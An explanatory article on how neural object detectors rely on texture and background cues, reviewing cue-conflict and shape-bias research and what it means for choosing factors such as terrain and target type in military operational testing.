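# Texture and background reliance in neural object detectors, and what it means for test factors such as "terrain" and "target type"

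## Detectors, visual cues and test factors

Object detection is the task of finding the objects in an image and naming each one. Neural networks, which learn the task from labelled example images, now do much of this work, from counting animals in wildlife photographs to picking out vehicles in aerial video. A network can recognise a tank by its shape, by the pattern of its paint, or by the ground on which tanks stood in the example images. Researchers call such properties cues, and they have found many networks that rely heavily on surface texture and background. A detector of that kind can fail to recognise the same tank in different paint or on different ground.

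This matters to military testers because they cannot test a system everywhere, so they describe the world with a few named conditions, such as "terrain" and "target type", and test the system in combinations of them. Computer vision and military testing use different terms, and this section uses some of both.

### What a detector outputs

A classifier takes a whole image and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "tank" or "truck". A detector takes the same image and outputs a list of any length, including zero, in which each entry has a rectangular box, a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. If an object is present and the detector reports nothing, that is a missed detection, or false negative. A false alarm is a box that does not contain the object named by its label.

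Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the hand-drawn box around a tank is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This detection counts as correct under the common requirement of an IoU of at least 0.5.

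For example, a detector run on a set of images containing four tanks might output five boxes labelled "tank", with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The first, second and fourth lie on tanks, the third on a boulder and the fifth on a shed. One tank gets no box. The user has to choose a confidence threshold, below which the system discards boxes. At a threshold of 0.5, four boxes remain and three are correct, so precision (the share of boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of tanks with a correct box) are both 3/4. At 0.8, only the first two boxes remain. Precision rises to 1, but recall falls to 1/2 because the tank boxed at 0.60 now counts as missed. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) therefore treats the threshold as a tunable parameter, and a count of missed detections means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

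Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) traces the metric back to the VOC2007 image-recognition challenge. In the example, each of the three correct boxes raises recall by a quarter, at precisions of 1, 1 and 3/4. Recall never reaches the last quarter, which therefore contributes 0, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69.

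The COCO dataset, a large collection of everyday photographs, introduced a stricter version of AP that averages the score over ten IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95 (*Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection*, 2022). The box that sits 20 pixels off passes the four loosest requirements and fails the other six. A fall in AP can therefore mean that the detector misses more tanks, or that it finds the same tanks but draws looser boxes. Most neural detectors are also poorly calibrated, according to *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021), so boxes at confidence 0.9 are not correct nine times in ten.

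### From pixels to a label

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and records how well the pixels at each position match each filter's pattern, such as an edge or a spot of colour. The next layer applies new filters to those records, so it responds to combinations of edges. The region of the image that can affect a single value grows slowly from layer to layer, from 3 pixels across to 5 and then 7, but it grows faster where the network shrinks the grid between layers. A typical classifier then averages the final grid over all positions and computes the class scores from the averages. Averaging discards how the features were arranged, so if many small regions each contain a piece of camouflage pattern, the score for "tank" can be high whether or not those regions together form a tank. A deep convolutional network can also represent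 a whole outline, since its late layers draw on most of the image, but its design doesn't require it to.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. In every layer, the model computes how much weight each patch should give to every other patch, then adds in the other patches' information in proportion to those weights, a step called attention. A patch showing the end of a gun barrel and a patch showing the rear wheel can therefore affect each other in the first layer. This makes it easier for the model to use an object's overall outline, but also distant background. A transformer can still decide from local patches where these are enough to predict the label.

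Detectors use a network of either kind as their first stage and add layers that predict boxes and labels. The box is only an output and does not limit which pixels affect the prediction, so the confidence score for a tank can depend on pixels well outside the tank's box.

### Why training rewards any cue that works

Training starts from arbitrary parameter values. The training program feeds in an image, measures how far the output is from the correct label (the loss), adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. The loss depends only on the output and the label, not on which pixels produced the output.

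Suppose that 900 of 1,000 tank pictures show sand, but only 100 of 1,000 truck pictures do. The rule "sand means tank, no sand means truck" then labels 90 per cent of the pictures correctly without any information about the vehicle, and each step towards that rule in training lowers the loss. If the developers set aside some of the same pictures for a final check, the rule scores about 90 per cent there too, so the check does not expose it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcut learning" for cases where a model learns a rule that works on data like its training data but fails on other data. They argue that many separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of it. It also occurs with data other than photographs of objects, as in a sheet-metal manufacturing case in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*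 (2024), where models meant to predict product quality from the applied forces relied on production speed instead.

A correlation in the data explains why a shortcut is available, but not which cue a network will use when several are available. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by training networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks still favoured some cues, mostly simple ones such as colour. The researchers' explanation is roughly that, among all the parameter settings that fit the training data, far more use a simple cue than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a setting that uses a simple cue.

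*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) goes further by letting cues differ in predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily a network can extract the feature). It uses synthetic data to measure how much networks over-rely on the more available feature when another is more predictive. The familiar examples are relying on texture over shape, which experiments revealed using images where the two deliberately conflict, and relying on background over the object.

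Both studies used mostly controlled data, so neither measures how much a particular military detector depends on sand. They do suggest that a network may not rely on a tank's outline even when the outline is the most reliable cue in the images.

### The cues in one picture

Take a photograph of a tank on sand, with a fuel truck parked beside it. A detector has at least these cues to work with:

| In the picture | Kind of cue | What can change it while the tank stays a tank |
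|---|---|---|
| Outline of hull, turret and barrel together | Global shape: the overall outline and arrangement | Viewing angle, a wall or net in front |
| Contours of single wheels, or of the end of the barrel | Local shape: contours of parts within small regions | Mud, side skirts, low resolution |
| Paint pattern | Texture (a surface pattern whose statistics repeat across a region) and colour | Repainting, dust, netting |
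| Sand | Background: the pixels outside the object | Driving somewhere else |
| Track marks behind the tank | Background | Wind, hard ground |
| Fuel truck | Context: the background together with co-occurring objects and the object's position and scale in the scene | The truck leaves |

These cues mostly appear together in the training pictures, so a high score on similar pictures does not show which of them the detector depends on.

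Sand can affect a detector's result in two ways that are easily confused. It can make the target less visible, as when a tan tank on tan sand has a faint outline that a human observer would also struggle to see. It can also raise or lower the detector's score for "tank" because of which objects appeared on sand in the training images, even when the outline is clear. Background reliance refers to the second effect.

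### Factors, levels and confounding

An operational test measures how a new system performs under conditions like those of its intended use. There are usually many such conditions. The National Academies' *Use of Experimental Design in Operational Testing* lists terrain, weather, types of attack and obscurants such as smoke. Testers choose which combinations to run using design of experiments, a method the statistician Ronald Fisher developed at an English agricultural station in the 1920s and 1930s.

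The terms are simple enough. Telford (2007), in *A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments*, defines factors as the inputs that testers vary and responses as the performance measures that result. The values of a factor are its levels. One combination of levels is a cell, and a full factorial design runs every cell. Here is a made-up case with two factors, in which the response is the percentage of vehicles that a detector finds:

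| | Tank | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 90 | 80 |
| Woodland | 50 | 70 |

The main effect of a factor is the difference that it makes on average over the other factors. The desert average is 85 and the woodland average 60, so terrain has a main effect of 25 points. For target type the averages are 70 and 75, a difference of only 5. But the move from desert to woodland costs 40 points for tanks and 10 for trucks. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another in this way, the two factors interact. Telford writes such results as a polynomial with levels coded as +1 and −1. With T = +1 for desert and V = +1 for tank, the table becomes

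Y = 72.5 + 12.5·T − 2.5·V + 7.5·T·V

where each coefficient is half the difference between the two levels and the last term carries the interaction. A tester who looked only at main effects would conclude that target type hardly matters, and would overlook the cell where half the tanks go missing.

Suppose next that the testers had tanks only at the desert range and trucks only at the woodland range. They would get two numbers, 90 and 70, but could not tell whether the vehicle or the terrain caused the difference. This is confounding, which the standards body ASTM defines as "combining indistinguishably" the effect of one factor with that of another.

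Real test plans can confound their factors. In 2002 a National Academies panel reviewed the Army's plan for comparing the Stryker, a family of armoured vehicles, with a light infantry force. The plan, described in National Academies' *Operational Test Design and Evaluation of the Interim Armored Vehicle*, varied mission type, terrain (urban or rural), time of day and the intensity of the opposing force. All the missions were to take place at Fort Knox, the infantry's first and the Stryker's afterwards. The panel objected, in National Academies' *Statistical Design*, that foliage and temperature might change between the two blocks and that their effects could be mistaken for a difference between the forces. It also found that in one company's stability missions the enemy was stronger in the urban runs than in the rural ones, which confounded terrain with intensity. The panel listed conditions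 that the plan did not vary, including the density and height of buildings and the types of road. The test concerned vehicles and their crews, not image recognisers, but its two-level terrain factor left these details of buildings and roads unspecified.

### A documented factor list

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) asks test planners to list factors and levels and explain how they will vary and control each one. The office is reworking its policy and manuals, but its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reaffirms its support for design of experiments. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, a worked example for planners, gives such a list for a precision-guided weapon that has an infrared seeker and must hit stationary targets on land and moving ships at sea.

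The land design has four factors. Terrain is desert, mountain, urban or littoral (coastal). Target orientation is a horizontal or vertical face, contrast is high or low, and the sun is below or above half its peak elevation. An aircraft carries the weapon through each of the 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 cells three times without releasing it, for a total of 96 runs. The main response is the distance between the seeker's aim point and the planned one. The testers demonstrate camouflage in separate runs rather than including it as a factor.

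No design includes both terrain and target type. Target type is a factor in the design for ships, where its four levels combine small or large (divided at 100 feet) with slow or fast (divided at 15 knots). The other factors are sun elevation, target range, the angle from which the weapon approaches, and two yes-or-no factors for defences. One of these, "seeker defenses", combines infrared countermeasures, camouflage and the presence of other shipping, so it doesn't separate changes in texture from changes in context.

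In the land runs, all the littoral runs are at Corpus Christi, all the mountain runs are at Independence, and the desert runs are at Trona and, for one target, Ballarat. Within the littoral runs, each combination of orientation and contrast corresponds to one structure. For example, the low-contrast horizontal target is always the command center wall, and the high-contrast horizontal target is always a hangar. Humidity, which the testers record but don't treat as a factor, is high in every littoral and urban run and low in every mountain and desert run. A difference in results between the littoral and desert runs could therefore come from the terrain, the humidity or the particular buildings.

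The example doesn't identify the seeker's software as a neural network, and the planners may have had good reasons, from experience with the older seeker, to expect these factors to dominate. More generally, factors and their levels together "describe the battlespace conditions", according to a briefing by the Air Force's operational test centre, AFOTEC (2009). That description matters more for a neural detector, because its output can shift with small changes in the input and depends in complex ways on its training data, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns. Two runs can both be labelled "desert" and "tank" and still differ in paint, sand colour, track marks and what is parked nearby, so naming the terrain and the target type may not fix what the model responds to.

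## Cue-conflict images: when shape and texture disagree

A new coat of paint changes a tank's texture but not its shape. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture nearly always indicate the same label, so researchers make images where they conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin, and record which label the network gives. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version of this test that most later work uses. CNN stands for convolutional neural network, and ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, used to train many vision models.

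At the time, the usual account was that such networks combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. Some scattered findings conflicted with this account. Networks could still classify pictures after scrambling destroyed the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lack the texture.

### Making the images

The researchers chose 16 categories, including airplane, bear, bottle, car, cat, elephant and truck. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category, and 48 texture images, three per category. For an animal, the texture image is a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no such pattern, so its texture image shows many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only source images that all four tested networks classified correctly.

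The researchers first removed the texture by turning the object photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings of the objects' edges. The networks did much worse than people on both. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on a drawing just because it looks unlike anything in the training set, so this result could not settle whether the networks relied on texture. The conflict images partly avoid this problem because they look more like photographs.

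The technique behind them is style transfer, which uses an existing convolutional network to separate what is in an image from how its surface looks. Let F_ik be the response of filter i at position k in one layer of that network. The full set of F values records which features occur where, and serves as the "content" of the image. The "style" is a table of sums over all positions:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

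Each entry of G is large if filters i and j tend to respond strongly in the same places. Because each entry sums over positions, G does not record where those places are, and rearranging the patches of an elephant's skin would change it little. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its F values resemble those of the cat photograph and its G values resemble those of the elephant skin.

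Pairing every object with every texture would give 160 × 48 = 7,680 images. The researchers used 1,280, five for each of the 256 combinations of shape category and texture category. They left 80 of these out of the scoring because both cues come from the same category and so don't conflict.

Ten people then classified the images. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds (the paper's appendix gives 200), followed by a noise pattern meant to stop further visual processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that no answer was right or wrong and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes onto the 16, so that "tabby cat" counted as cat. For the cat with elephant skin, the top three classes from ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network,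 were Indian elephant (63.9 per cent), indri, a lemur (26.4), and black swan (9.6).

### The shape-bias score

The score uses only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Here n_shape is the number of images for which the answer matches the shape, and n_texture is the number for which it matches the texture. A later study, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), reports a ResNet-50 that matched the shape on 11.7 per cent of the 1,200 conflict images (about 140) and the texture on 48.4 per cent (about 580). The network's shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 per cent. The score excludes the remaining 480 or so images, for which the network gave some third answer.

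Shape bias therefore measures which cue a model follows when shape and texture disagree. It can rise without the model getting any better at recognising shapes. If the same network had still matched 140 shapes but only 290 textures, its shape bias would have been 33 per cent. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise this among several objections to the benchmark.

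Geirhos and colleagues obtained these scores in 2018:

| | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

The preference for texture also appeared in much deeper networks and in one trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images. It was weaker in a control experiment that is closer to repainting a vehicle. The researchers cut an object's silhouette out of a texture image and left everything around it white, so the false texture stayed inside the outline instead of affecting the whole frame, as it does in style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues found the control results hard to interpret because the cut-out images do not separate shape from texture cleanly. Still, the results are a reason not to read 22 per cent as a forecast of how often ResNet-50 would recognise a tank in unfamiliar paint.

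### Why texture can be enough

ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar shapes, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that telling them apart takes texture. There was also direct evidence that texture is enough for much of ImageNet. A classifier given only the G table from the style-transfer method, and so no information about arrangement, performed almost as well as the full network.

BagNets support the same point in another way. Brendel and Bethge designed them by altering ResNet-50 so that each value it computes depends on a square of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the smallest square covers about one six-hundredth of the area. A BagNet can detect fur or the rim of a wheel, but it cannot detect that two wheels sit under a car body.

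To test whether local patches are still enough to classify an image when texture is uninformative, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet. They gave every ImageNet picture the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. The outline of a lemur mostly survives, but its fur becomes brushwork unrelated to lemurs. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

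| | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 |

A network limited to 9-pixel squares still gets 70 per cent of ordinary photographs right by this measure, but only 10 per cent of stylised ones. The unrestricted network loses only 14 points. Small patches therefore contain much of the information in ImageNet, and restyling removes most of it. How much they contain will vary between sets of military images. If each type of vehicle appeared in its own paint, small patches could contain nearly all the information needed to identify it.

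### What stylised training changed

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81 per cent, against 22 per cent for the same architecture after ordinary training. The texture preference therefore came from the training images, not from convolution alone. The features learned from stylised images also transferred better: the stylised network reached 82.6 per cent top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs without further training, whereas the ordinary network reached only 16.4 per cent on stylised ones.

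Next, in the experiment that matters most for detection, the researchers used each of four versions of ResNet-50 as the first stage of Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them. They trained each detector on Pascal VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs with hand-drawn boxes. They then computed mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over the object classes, at an IoU of 0.5.

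| Training of the first stage | ImageNet accuracy, top answer only (%) | Detection mAP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues explain the gain by noting that the hand-drawn boxes follow an object's outline, so a network that represents outlines should place boxes better. The second row fits this explanation badly, because its network had the 81 per cent shape bias but its detector was no better than the ordinary one. That network was also far weaker on ordinary photographs, and its shape bias may have made up for this weakness, but the table cannot separate the two effects. The mixed recipes also gave the network twice as many training images, and the last one added a further round of training.

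The 4.4-point gain shows that adding stylised images to the training data helped this detector, but it isn't evidence that shape bias caused the gain. It also doesn't show whether the detector would find an object with an unfamiliar texture, because the objects in the Pascal VOC test photographs have their usual textures.

Results on degraded images were mixed too. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, fog and blur, the ordinary network had an error score of 76.7 (lower is better). Training on both sets lowered the score to 69.3, but stylised training alone gave 77.3. For defocus blur, stylised training alone raised the error from 74.7 to 88.8. The researchers suggest that the paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. A distant vehicle in hazy or unfocused video has few sharp edges.

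### Crops, colours and objectives

Stylised paintings turned out to be unnecessary. Hermann and colleagues first tested whether convolutional networks have a built-in difficulty with shape by training them on the conflict images themselves, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The networks learned the shape task at least as easily as the texture task. The same was true for Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a different, larger letter, so that shape and texture differ only in scale.

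The researchers then found a cause of texture bias in a routine step of ImageNet training. To add variety, the training program cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8 per cent of the picture, and enlarges it. A rectangle that small from a picture of a cat will often show fur but no outline. Training on the centre of each picture instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 per cent.

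Other routine alterations pushed the score up. The researchers applied them at random to half of the training images and added them one at a time:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Shape matches (%) | Texture matches (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
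| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| + alterations to three quarters of the images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

Here the matches to shape more than tripled, so the score did not rise only because matches to texture fell. But accuracy on ordinary photographs, where texture is often a good cue, dropped by 5.5 points.

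The training objective (what the network has to predict) had a smaller effect. SimCLR, which uses no class labels, trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph. It produced a shape bias of 37.0 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for ordinary training in the same experiments. But ordinary training with SimCLR's image alterations produced 40.4 per cent, which suggests that the alterations caused most of the increase.

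Networks that answered by texture still contained information about shape. A simple classifier using features from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 identified the correct shape of a conflict image 66.2 per cent of the time and the texture 80.9 per cent. It was less accurate on shape when it used features from after the step that averages them over all positions. Many detectors take their features from before that step, so an image-classification network's shape bias may not carry over to a detector with the same first stage.

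### Transformers and scale

Two studies disagree on whether attention, which links distant patches of an image, makes a network follow shape more. Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention over small neighbourhoods and found almost no difference in shape bias (20.2 per cent against 23.2). *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested transformers with attention across the whole image. Its DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters, had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50, with 23 million. The range of attention may explain the disagreement. But such transformers usually train with heavy image alterations, which greatly changed ResNet-50's score, so part of their advantage may come from how they are trained.

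When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S only on stylised images, its shape bias reached 93 per cent, close to the human figure, but it classified just 52.5 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. As a compromise, they also tried a network with two outputs, an ordinary one and one trained to imitate a shape-biased network. The ordinary output had a shape bias of 39 per cent and an accuracy of 75.3 per cent, while the shape-trained output had a shape bias of 47 per cent and an accuracy of 67.7 per cent.

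Later comparisons found that both architecture and training affect texture bias. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), transformers had a stronger shape bias than ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. Training on pairs of images and captions, a method known as CLIP, reduced the texture bias of both and nearly closed the gap between them.

*Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) links higher shape bias to larger transformers and larger patches. In *FlexiViT* (2022), larger patches raised the shape bias mainly because the model matched fewer textures rather than more shapes. Choosing larger patches might therefore not make a model better at recognising outlines.

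*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87 per cent for a transformer of that size, trained on about 4 billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Most vision models at the time scored between 20 and 30 per cent. The model and its training set were both very large, so it is unclear which of them produced the high shape bias. The result does show that neural networks do not always rely on texture more than shape.

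### Training schemes since 2025

Newer work gets similar scores from much smaller models by changing what the network trains on and in what order. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) modelled their training on infants' poor eyesight. They gathered measurements of human sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to age 25 and used them to build a filter for training images. Early in training, the images are blurred, lack fainter details and have little colour. The filter relaxes as training goes on. The test images are always sharp.

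An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34 per cent and an accuracy of 63.0. With one setting of the filter, shape bias rose to 70 per cent and accuracy to 65.0. A second setting gave a shape bias of 83 per cent but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and a third gave a shape bias of 90 per cent.

Blur contributed little here, although earlier work of this kind had usually suspected it as the cause. In a smaller comparison, the full filter gave a shape bias of 85 per cent, the contrast part alone 73 and the sharpness part alone 41. The researchers' explanation is that strong contrasts in a picture mostly trace the overall structure of objects, while faint ones mostly belong to texture. Shuffling the order of the stages lowered the score.

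Lu and colleagues then used a test that comes closer to measuring global shape. In its images, the elements of a scene are arranged to form an unrelated shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7 per cent of cases, and the variant with the strongest shape bias did so in 36.2 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reached only 14.3 per cent, although such networks score high on the cue-conflict test. A model can evidently score high on the cue-conflict test by relying on local shape, which mud or side skirts can hide on a vehicle.

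Other recent methods also weaken texture cues during training. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used data from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so pick up edges more reliably than surfaces. They trained an ordinary image network partly to imitate a network that had learned from these data. Its answers on cue-conflict images became much closer to those of humans. It classified 64.6 per cent of greyscale images correctly, against 62.4 per cent for the baseline, but its accuracy on colour photographs fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent. Kihara and colleagues describe the shift on cue-conflict images as a change in preference only, and don't claim that the network strictly relies less on texture.

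Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, trained networks on line drawings and then on colour photographs. They report a stronger shape bias and a rise in accuracy from 68.8 to 73.6 per cent on a small ten-class dataset. When they repeated the procedure with the first stage of YOLO-v8, a popular detector, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 67.9 to 68.8 per cent. This was a classification test, so it is at most a hint about how well the complete detector would find objects.

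Training methods that don't filter or redraw the images can also shift models towards shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), adding language to the training signal moved image classifiers markedly towards shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), models that learn to generate images as well as classify them leaned further towards shape than traditional convolutional networks. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a different task, separating an object from its background. Simple classifiers could do this using the internal features of recent transformers, and in several models they did so equally well after the researchers had randomised the textures. These transformers clearly have shape information available, but whether a detector built on one of them would use it depends on how the detector is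 trained.

### Asking a model to look at shape

A vision-language model joins an image network to a large language model so that a user can ask questions about a picture in words. A simple remedy for texture bias might therefore be to ask the model to identify the shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tried this on the models of the time. With a neutral question, most had a shape bias between 53 and 74 per cent, well above ResNet-50's 22 per cent and, in most cases, above the roughly 60 per cent of the CLIP image network that many of them contained.

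The researchers then asked the models to identify either "the primary shape" or "the primary texture", and used another language model to search for more effective wording. InternVL-Chat 1.1 responded most. Its shape bias was 68 per cent with the neutral question, 72 with the best wording for shape and 49 with the best wording for texture, with little change in accuracy. Instructions therefore shifted the model much further towards texture than towards shape. Instructions also had a limited effect on people in an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, where participants told to ignore the shape and report the texture still had a shape bias of about 70 per cent.

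Those models are now old. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (November 2026), Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues tested current open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families on seven other cue conflicts, and had people classify the same images. None of the seven sets shape against texture. The nearest combines the blurred form of one object with the fine detail of another, which is only a loose match because fine detail includes sharp edges as well as texture. People followed the coarse form 79.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 60.4 per cent for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8 for Qwen3.5-9B, and 42.1 and 44.1 for two versions of Gemma 4. Current models thus differ in which cue they favour and how strongly, so a tester could not infer one model's preference from another's.

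Prompts worked almost perfectly for some of the conflicts. When words lay across a picture of an object, Gemma-4-12B named the object in 93.4 per cent of cases by default, but followed the words in 98.7 per cent when the prompt told it to. For coarse and fine detail, the same kind of instruction moved the four models by only 7 to 15 points. The researchers traced such failures to the image network, which passed the language model little readily usable information about the cues that resisted prompting. Adding a few trained inputs to the image network raised the share of answers that followed the chosen level of detail to between 87 and 99 per cent. An operator who types "ignore the paint" might therefore see little effect, and whoever trains the model would have to fix the problem.

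## Removing one cue at a time

Shape and texture agree in most photographs, unlike in cue-conflict images, so a second kind of experiment weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy the network loses. The two methods seem to give opposite results for an ordinary ResNet-50, partly because they measure different things and partly because of how Geirhos and colleagues made the conflict images.

### Objections to the conflict images

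Style transfer applies the false texture to the whole image, so the cat with elephant skin also has an elephant-skin background. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) measured the effect of this background texture by turning the backgrounds white. They used the same ResNet-50 throughout, without retraining it.

| Change to the conflict images | Shape bias (%) | Images answered by either cue (%) |
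|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 65.8 |
| White background | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7 | 57.1 |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1 | 42.7 |

Halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but cuts the area of its texture to a quarter, which may be why shape bias kept rising. The last score is based on fewer answers because the network followed neither cue in more than half of those images. Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on synthetic pictures that combined simple shapes, patterns and coloured circles. The networks tended to prefer whichever feature covered more pixels, and their preference reversed when the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features.

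Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, borrowed a procedure from research on children. They compared a network's internal features for one image with its features for two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. When the texture filled the whole background, an ordinary ResNet-50's features were closer to those of the shape match in only 2 per cent of trials. This share rose steadily as the background faded, but ended only slightly above half. Vision transformers reached 70 to 80 per cent. The aligned silhouettes may have raised these shares, because even an untrained ResNet-50 favoured shape. When the researchers moved the objects to random positions, all the models still favoured shape more often than texture.

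*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a larger comparison of 86 networks. Masking the background raised shape-bias scores substantially, by about as much as training on stylised images did, even though masking doesn't change the network.

So the original score depended partly on how much of the frame the false texture covered. A repainted tank in an ordinary landscape is closer to the masked images, while a tank under netting that matches the foliage around it is closer to the originals.

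Style transfer also mixes the cues. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the transferred "texture" includes colour and pieces of contour. Kim and colleagues checked for such leakage by comparing networks' per-class accuracy on the conflict images with that on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue rose and fell with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that the cue mostly tests local shape. Accuracy on the texture cue was also related to accuracy on edge drawings, although a pure texture would contain no contours.

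People find the texture cue hard to read as well. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the conflict images, the participants got the shape right 78 per cent of the time and the texture 42 per cent. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 for full agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Some participants in the original experiment may therefore have answered by shape because they could not identify the texture. Participants in that experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed the shapes of objects, and Burgert and colleagues and Tartaglini and colleagues suspect that this nudged them towards shape.

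The scoring has two problems. Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that matches the shape on 8 per cent of images and the texture on 2 per cent gets the same score as one that matches them on 80 and 20 per cent. The benchmark also considers only 16 categories and ignores any other label the network ranks higher. Kim and colleagues found that the top answer of convolutional networks among all ImageNet labels matched the shape in 4 per cent of conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent. When the answers were restricted to the 16 categories, the figures rose to 20 and 30 per cent.

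Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue by itself. For ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, it uses white contours on black. For ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry, it uses rearranged patches from inside the object. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The score for each cue is

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i

where r_i is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all labels for image i, and N is the number of images. A correct class in first place counts 1, in second place 1/2, and so on.

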